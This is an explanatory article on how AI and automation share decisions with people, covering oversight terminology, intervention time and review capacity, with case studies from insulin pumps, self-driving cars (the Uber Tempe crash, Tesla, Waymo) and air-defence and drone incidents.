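# AI as a continuous assistant in human decisions, from weapons and cars to personal advisers and brain implants

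## What assistance, deliberation and oversight mean

AI decision assistance is the use of AI to inform, propose or carry out choices that people would otherwise make alone. Cars, air defences and military targeting staffs already rely on it, many people now take everyday advice from chatbots, and some implanted devices adjust their own stimulation of the brain. Human oversight is a person's ability to check what an AI system proposes or does, and to correct or stop it while that still helps. How much oversight a person can exercise depends first on how the person and the system divide the work. A decision on a hospital ward illustrates the range of possible divisions.

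Suppose a patient is on an insulin drip and a sensor shows their blood sugar falling. The machine may only inform, showing the curve on a screen and leaving the nurse to decide what to do. It may recommend, adding "halve the rate" to the screen with buttons to accept or refuse. It may act unless stopped, halving the rate after two minutes if the nurse has not cancelled. Or it may act alone, and the nurse finds the change in the record at the end of her shift. The patient, the drug and perhaps even the software are the same in each case. The difference is what happens if the nurse does nothing, since the drip continues at the same rate when the machine only informs or recommends, but slows when it acts unless stopped or acts alone.

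The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's design standard for human factors, defines automation as a device's "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. This definition fits the pump that acts alone, but it fits the other arrangements poorly because the nurse still has work to do, and that work is different from before. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) centres on the point that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A pump that recommends an action has taken over the gathering, the analysis and much of the choosing. The nurse who presses "accept" formally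 makes the decision, but she keeps little more than the last stage.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for this division describe a person's place in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons this way. It also counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because Human Rights Watch considered a person with very limited supervision to be effectively out of the loop. Similarly, a cancel button beside a hospital bed does not put a nurse on the loop if no nurse can reach it within the two minutes available.

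The US military uses other terms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The directive also classes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override, as autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" with "on the loop".

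The US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing such a requirement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the policy. The directive's standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US delegation to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level changes with the environment. That is a fair reason for not fixing a number, but it leaves the standard without a rule for how much time an operator must have or how many targets one operator may handle.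 The wording may soon change, because by July 2026 the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

The loop terms describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. The Patriot air defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use this example to question any fixed line between weapons that decide and software that advises. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which its maker Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final call on each target. If so, the drone could run under supervision alone, but its users chose to keep a person in the loop and could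 change that without buying a new drone.

### Decision support and continuous assistance

A decision support system is software that gathers data and recommends an option, which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote them largely as elaborate decision trees. With machine learning, developers now do much of the work by training systems on data instead of writing rules. Blanchard and Bruun use the term more broadly, for any tool that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends what to do, even if it does only one of these. They consider the risk from such software indirect, because a false identification on a screen does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, whereas one made by an autonomous weapon can kill at once. The safety of a support system therefore depends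 on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore it.

American medical law has turned that condition into a test. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other criteria, it lets them independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device under the agency's oversight. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) attributes this distinction to the agency's position that software for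 time-critical decisions might not leave clinicians enough time for independent review. The agency has therefore accepted that a right to check a recommendation is of little use to someone with no time to do so, though it has not said where "time-critical" begins.

A continuous assistant is an AI system that stays present across a person's or group's decisions, keeps a memory of them and can speak or act unasked. Suppose a woman has an assistant that reads her mail and calendar. It has a record that she turned down two jobs because of the commute, and on the morning of a third interview it sends her an unrequested note on the train times. An ordinary decision support system waits for somebody to bring it a question, but this assistant has picked the question, the moment and the one consideration, commuting, that she will have in mind as she walks in. Even if the note is useful and accurate,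 sending it plays a larger part in her decision than answering a question would have. The same assistant might also inform her about the interview, recommend a reply to her landlord and pay a bill by itself in a single morning, so no single loop term, such as "human in the loop", describes it for a whole day.

### Deliberation and misplaced trust

Deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons and alternatives before choosing. A driver deliberates when considering whether to sell the car, but not when braking for a child in the road. Fast reactions can still be sound. An anaesthetist who has practised for a blocked airway can respond correctly before she could explain why, because someone weighed the options earlier and wrote the drill.

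Machines can also carry out earlier deliberation. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as executing decisions that people made in advance and in general form. People choose a type of target, for example, and the weapon applies that choice to a particular object. The Department of Defense directive adds limits of time and area, and requires a weapon that cannot keep within them to end the engagement or get more input from its operator. The objection that nobody deliberated about a machine's action is therefore often too quick, because somebody may have done so months before. The harder question is whether they considered the case that came up. The designers of the insulin pump surely thought about falling blood sugar, but perhaps not about a sensor that came loose while the patient slept.

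A person reviewing a machine's advice may show automation bias, which means following the advice when it is wrong or missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the insulin case, the loose sensor reads too low, the screen recommends halving the rate, and the nurse accepts, although a finger-prick test an hour ago showed the patient's sugar was high. If the sensor had instead stuck at a normal reading while the patient grew pale and confused, she might have walked past because the screen was green. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal briefing on the medical guidance, reports that the FDA expects clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

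Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right. For example, a doctor who saw the insulin pump's software make a serious error last week overrides its correct recommendation for a patient, and the patient's blood sugar drops too low.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, and an acceptance rate is not enough to distinguish either from good judgement. If the software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right, a nurse who accepts them all makes 10 mistakes, while one who rejects exactly the 10 bad ones makes none. A third nurse who rejects 10 at random will, on average, reject nine good recommendations and accept nine bad ones, making 18 mistakes. The second and third nurses have the same 90 per cent acceptance rate, but the third does worse than the nurse who accepted everything. A hospital that tells its staff to "push back more" without giving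 them a way to tell good advice from bad may well make things worse.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first sign that a system is wrong and the moment harm can no longer be prevented. Supervision can work only if a person gets through four steps inside it:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act < time to harm**

Suppose the sensor sticks at a high reading and the pump raises the dose. From the first odd sign, the ward has ten minutes to prevent serious harm to the patient (the numbers here are invented). The nurse is at another bed and notices after four minutes. She needs three more to work out whether the problem is the sensor, the pump or the patient, one to decide what to do, and one to stop the drip and give sugar. That takes nine minutes in total, so the patient is safe. If an alarm in the next room delays her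 by two minutes, the total is eleven, and the supervision fails even though she has not been careless.

The Department of Defense directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon states the right-hand side of this inequality in words: operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Its rules for controls and displays affect the left-hand side. Clear feedback on the system's status reduces the time needed to notice, a display that trained operators can readily understand reduces the time needed to understand, and plain procedures for switching functions off reduce the time needed to act. Good controls help least with choosing, which is the step where deliberation has to happen.

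The window for intervening opens at the first sign of a fault, which can come late. AI can fail in ways that people barely perceive, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that some faults become noticeable only after significant harm. In those cases the window is zero, however alert the person is.

The same sum applies to a human in the loop, with the default reversed. If an officer has to approve each interception and takes too long, nothing fires and the missile lands. If the defence fires unless she stops it, and she takes too long, it may hit an airliner. Choosing between the two arrangements is largely a matter of deciding which mistake people would rather make when they run out of time. For a car that hands control back to its driver, the whole sum has to fit into seconds.

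### Review capacity

A single decision can leave plenty of time and a thousand of them none. Review capacity is the number of person-minutes available for checking each machine proposal:

**review capacity = reviewers × minutes on duty ÷ proposals**

Suppose an office has 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, for a total of 20 × 720 = 14,400 minutes. If the software produces 1,000 proposals in that shift, a reviewer can spend 14.4 minutes on each. If it produces 10,000, a reviewer can spend only 86 seconds on each, even though the office has the same number of reviewers and still requires a person to approve every proposal. To get back to 14.4 minutes, the office would need 200 reviewers.

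Even these figures overstate the time available for each review, since they assume that nobody eats, attends a meeting or waits for a file to load. They are also averages. If half of the 1,000 proposals arrive in a single hour and cannot wait, the 20 reviewers have 1,200 minutes for 500 proposals, or 2.4 minutes each. Adding checks leaves less time for each one unless staff are added too. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With three stages and the same 20 people, 14.4 minutes becomes 4.8 for each check, and 86 seconds becomes 29. The recommendation may be right, but following it without shortening each check would require many more reviewers or many fewer targets.

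The arithmetic gives the time available for review, not the quality of the review. An experienced reviewer may need ten seconds to see that a proposal is absurd, while a tired one can spend fifteen minutes confirming what is already on the screen. But the formula can show that some approvals were given without a real check. If a real check takes ten minutes, the office can make at most 1,440 in a shift. If it reports 10,000 approvals, at least 8,560 of them had no such check, even if the procedure required one.

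The problem also arises outside hospitals and targeting software such as the US military's Maven Smart System. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions of military software. This puts a human in the loop, but whether that person has time to read the code depends on how much of it the AI writes.

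### Three ways of outrunning deliberation

An AI can act before a person has finished deliberating. The intervention window is then shorter than the four steps take, so the person has the formal power to stop the machine but cannot use it. The extreme case is a device that stimulates the brain, which may take effect before the person has begun to deliberate.

It can also propose too much. Each decision might allow hours of review if it were the only one, but the others reduce the capacity to review it. The two problems can occur together, and the Pentagon's directive provides for both. It normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles by engaging materiel targets (objects, not people) to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks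 that come too fast or in too great a number. The Department of Defense therefore asks for the least special permission to do without human approval in some of the situations where that approval would be hardest to obtain. This makes sense because an incoming rocket is a narrow and fairly recognisable kind of target, and the people in its path have no better option. The same reasoning does not apply to decisions about people when the facts are in dispute.

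Finally, AI can shape the options before the person starts to think, and neither quantity measures that. Even if the nurse has a full hour and only one patient, she may carefully weigh "halve the rate" and "leave the rate" without considering "check the sensor", because it isn't on her screen. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that military support systems routinely "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Wood and colleagues explain where this happens using a well-known military model, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Support software is used mostly in observing and orienting, when it sorts raw data into a picture of the situation, and it can then also rank the possible courses of action. A person who joins only at the deciding stage chooses from the options that remain. Blanchard and Bruun note that targeting software that sets priorities influences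 which potential targets its users see at all.

This last claim is harder to test than the other two, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue for it but do not measure it. Every commander with a staff and every patient with a doctor chooses from a list somebody else drew up, so narrowing the options is not a fault in itself. Blanchard and Bruun count freeing people from sifting data, so that they can do higher-order thinking, among the intended benefits of these systems. Narrowing becomes a problem when the person cannot recover the options the software left out. A human adviser can at least say what she considered and dropped. Showing the basis for a recommendation, as the American medical rule calls for, helps a nurse judge "halve the rate" but does not tell her that there was a third option.

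## Cars that act first and ask the driver to take over

A driver has far less time to think than the nurse beside the insulin pump. At 108 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to take over from the car's software travels 90 metres before steering or braking. Manufacturers deal with this in different ways. Some cars brake by themselves in an emergency, some steer continuously while the driver watches, some let the driver look away until an alarm sounds, and some taxis have no driver.

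### How the car decides

Driving software runs through a loop of sensing, prediction, planning and action many times a second. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) details the loop in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software grouped their readings into objects, worked out how each was moving and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted where each object would go from its class and its past movement. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan, and the steering, throttle and brakes carried out the new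 one.

A mistake early in the loop can pass through the later stages unnoticed. If the software mistakes a woman walking across the road for a stationary object at the roadside, it predicts that she will stay put and plans to drive on. The car then doesn't brake, even though its brakes work. The driver gets no warning from the ride, which feels as smooth as it would if everything were working.

### Who watches the road

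Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to a person and intervenes at the last moment. Volvo, which had built the car that Uber modified, later simulated how its standard system would have handled the Tempe crash. In the simulation, the system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, so a driver would have had 1.1 seconds to act before the car braked on its own.

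SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades sustained driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The United Nations (2024) rules for approving such assistance leave responsibility with the driver. At Level 3 the car watches the road too, so the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car issues a request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and at Level 5 it would need none anywhere.

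If the driver does nothing, a Level 2 car may drive into something its software has missed. A Level 3 car has to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over, and a Level 4 car has no one on board to ask.

Companies that run driverless taxis can instead keep helpers in a remote centre. If a car stops at a barrier its software cannot interpret, a helper can look through the cameras and indicate which side to pass. This suits problems that can wait, but a helper who needs 20 seconds to understand the scene cannot respond in time when a child runs into the road. Remote help also depends on having enough helpers. Suppose that 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help an hour, which keeps about 33 helpers busy. If a power cut stops 300 cars at once and 40 helpers are on duty, the last car waits about 15 minutes, at two minutes per car. The delay need not hurt anyone,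 but a stopped car may block an ambulance.

### What a takeover involves

A driver who hears a takeover request has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose between braking and steering, get hands and feet back to the controls, and act. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, measuring the time from the alarm, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first intervention. The studies yielded 520 group averages, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because these are group averages, a single driver can be slower than the figures show.

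At 30 metres a second, a car travels 82 metres during the average takeover. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64, so the driver needs about 146 metres to stop. In experiments that compared drivers with and without a handheld device, holding one added 1.33 seconds to the takeover on average, or another 40 metres.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a generous time budget than when they had a tight one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. Some fast takeovers were dangerous because drivers under time pressure braked or steered too violently.

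Real drivers may be slower to take over than these averages. Participants were about a second quicker at their second takeover than at their first, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, whereas an owner may go months between requests. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages also left out participants who never reacted, who are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not name a safe time budget. They describe one earlier review that concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded that ten seconds was adequate.

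Other researchers have since focused on how much the time needed to take over varies between drivers, and on silent failures, in which the automation can no longer handle the driving but no alarm sounds. In some experiments, researchers try to gain time by detecting the driver's intention to brake from brain signals before the foot moves.

### Ten seconds under the UN rule

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper in the European Commission's research repository, describes the regulation as the first global one for approving automated driving systems. According to the United Nations treaty record (2020), the regulation came into force in January 2021 and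 has 57 parties. The speed limit was originally 60 km/h and is now 130 km/h.

After issuing a takeover request, the car must keep driving and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start at once.

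At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres during the 10-second wait. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal limit for this manoeuvre, takes another 112 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to be able to stop before reaching it, so the request has to come about 410 metres ahead unless the car slows down while waiting.

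The radars on Uber's car reached up to 180 metres, which a car covers in six seconds at this speed, so a car with similar sensors could not give the driver ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with an imminent collision by itself, braking fully if necessary. The car asks the driver to take over for things like roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.

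The car also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it issues a takeover request and waits another ten seconds. A driver who faints just after the last sign could be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car starts to stop. At 30 metres a second, it would travel 1,650 metres in that time. The regulation allows this gap because the car must "manage all situations including failures" while the system is active. The gap would be unacceptable if safety depended on the driver.

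This rule may later cover fewer cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

### The crash in Tempe

In 2018, Uber's test car relied on its human operator far more than the UN rule would allow. On the night of 18 March, it was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with the software driving and one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

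| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classed as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Class changes repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
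| 1.2 | Classed as a bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer round; holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been. It tracked her for more than four seconds as she crossed the road but kept treating her as a new object. Its design also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

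Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car alerted the operator less than four metres before impact.

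The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. But she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and people are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber had cut the crew from two to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing her.

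The car left the factory with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which did not need the operator to act. In Volvo's simulation, this braking alone avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But the British firm Thatcham Research reconstructed the crash on a test track, and there a standard car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had the Volvo system switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between their commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, left Volvo's braking on, phased out the delay and put a second operator back in the car.

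### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so its drivers have much the same job as Uber's operator. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that the agency had counted 62 complaints by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. According to the regulators, many drivers in these accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

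Even a driver who is ready to take over may not have enough time. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). Braking comfortably, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 28 metres to stop. Braking very hard, at 8, it needs 14. The driver has no sign that the software has missed the light until the car is less than 28 metres away and still not slowing. She then has just under a second before even hard braking is too late. In the Level 2 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, takeovers took 2.14 seconds on average. She could brake early whenever she has a doubt, but then she would be doing much of the driving herself.

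*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths in the United States in crashes where FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver-assistance system, was on. This does not establish that either system caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of driverless Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is three videos, with no reported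 crashes or injuries, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### Waymo's safety record

The best independent figures on driverless cars are for Waymo, a sister company of Google. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

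Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies must report minor bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the researchers read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them. A stricter or looser reader would have reached a different figure, but Waymo's crash rate would have to be 3.2 times higher to match the human rate. If Waymo's reports resemble the rest, about 70 per cent of them would have had to count, rather than 22 per cent.

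The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver. The study also covers city streets more than fast roads. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026, citing problems around construction sites.

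Waymo's own claims are larger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September statement that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. Combined with the 82% reduction, that implies about 185 such crashes where Waymo's benchmark predicted about 1,025. Fakti.bg's *Waymo claims its autonomous taxis are involved in 95% fewer serious accidents* reports an even larger reduction in crashes that kill or seriously injure, but the counts are small. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, gives Waymo's rate for these crashes in Phoenix as 0.01 per million miles, against 0.10 for people. Over the 68.6 million miles Waymo had driven there, that is roughly one crash where the benchmark predicts seven, so one or two more would change the percentage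 noticeably.

### Whether a poor supervisor is worse than none

Waymo's record is good evidence that a driverless car can be safer than the average driver on the streets it serves. It does not directly show that removing a supervisor makes a car safer, because that depends on how safe the same car would be with one. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles. A supervisor who catches 95 per cent of the errors lets one through every 200,000 miles, and a poor one who catches half lets one through every 20,000. Removing even the poor supervisor doubles the rate of uncaught errors, which makes the car more dangerous unless her own sudden braking and steering cause at least as many crashes as she prevents.

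The result changes if the company would have built a different car without the operator. Uber let its software hold back the brakes because an operator was there to use them, so when she looked away the car had no working safeguard. Taking her out of the seat would not by itself have saved the woman killed in Tempe, but a company that knows nobody will brake has to make the car brake itself. If doing so cuts the errors to one in 100,000 miles, the driverless car is five times safer than the old car with a poor supervisor, but still only half as safe as the old car with a good one.

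So the claim can be true only of a car whose software has improved by more than the supervisor contributed. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can at least compare its cars with human drivers. ConsumerAffairs notes that other companies do not have to disclose comparable figures. Tesla's Cybercab has no controls for a supervisor to use, so its safety in traffic depends on its software. Without its mileage, nobody outside Tesla can calculate its crash rate.

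## Air defences and drones that act within seconds

A warship can't detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is fairly close, because the curve of the Earth hides it. A radar 20 metres up first detects a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. If the ship needs to hit it 5 kilometres out, and its interceptor takes six seconds to get that far, the crew has about 70 seconds to notice the missile, identify it, decide and fire. Against a missile three times as fast, the crew has about 20 seconds, twice as long as a Level 3 car gives its driver to take over. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has seven seconds for each of the slower ones, or two for each of the faster ones.

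Armed forces therefore automated air defence long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic mode. The Patriot missile system and Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, also have automatic modes. These systems mostly apply rules that engineers wrote, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

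### What the crew decides in advance

Officers do most of their thinking before an attack. They mark out the area to defend and the corridors that friendly and civilian aircraft will use. They define what counts as a threat, such as anything on a ballistic path that will come down inside the defended area, and decide how many interceptors to fire at it. They also choose a rule for doubtful cases. Under "weapons tight", in American usage, a crew may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, which is far more dangerous for an airliner with a broken transponder (the radio that identifies an aircraft to radars).

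During the attack, the crew can still hold fire on one object, correct its label, change the mode or shut the system down. But to do any of this they need a reason to doubt what they have been told, and they have about a minute to find one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The software had classed the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just any Iraq might have had, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The plane's transponder had probably failed.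 The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check its information against anyone else's.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the software reported a ballistic missile and the crew received an order to bring the launchers to "ready". The crew meant only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

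In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and noted that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks that the designers had in mind. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly plane for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator trained to assume that every alarm meant a missile would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

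### Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988, a crew with largely correct data had made a much deadlier mistake. On 3 July, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. The captain ordered them to fire, and two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

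Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry for the US Navy (1988) compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. But men in the ship's control room reported that it was descending and speeding up. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, because he had left his equipment reading replies from the airport after the airliner had moved on. Fogarty suggested that stress had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

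The ship's displays made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, so he relied on men who read the numbers aloud from smaller screens.

The official accounts differ on several points. The Pentagon first announced that the plane had been descending and outside the corridor, but Fogarty's inquiry contradicted both claims. Fogarty partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out that the Americans had sent most of their warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The US government maintained that the ship had been in international waters, but Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer at the time of the attack, conceded in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

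A crew with a minute or two to decide does not know whether to trust its machine less, which might have helped the Patriot crews, or more, which might have helped the Vincennes crew. Aegis might also have fired on the airliner if it had been left to act on its own. It had recorded the right altitude and speed, but whether it fired would have depended on the rules the crew had set, and an unidentified aircraft flying towards a ship in battle might have met them. More specific changes could have helped in each case, such as narrower criteria for the Patriot and an arrow on the Vincennes captain's screen showing whether the aircraft was climbing. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate tracking the same airliner, had already judged that it was no threat.

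### Drones that finish an attack alone

Small attack drones often lose contact with their operators just before they strike. Hills and buildings block the radio signal near the ground, and the enemy may be jamming it around the target. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for this last stretch. The operator flies the drone by its camera and marks a target on the screen. The software then follows the target from one image to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link drops.

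By that point, the operator has chosen the object, judged that it is a lawful target and decided to attack it now. But a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target, flying at 25 metres a second, has another 20 seconds to fly, and nobody can call it off if a child walks up to the lorry. The software may also switch to a similar lorry if the first one passes behind a building. Under the US directive, this drone would normally count as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. A drone that searches an area by itself leaves much more to the software, since its operator has chosen a place and a type of target but may never have seen what it hits.

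Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said its drones hit a target only on an operator's command. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians. The practice is compatible with terminal guidance, because the operator can give the command before the link drops. Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open, and his company is working on reducing the operator's role. Developers may therefore leave less of the decision to operators as the software improves.

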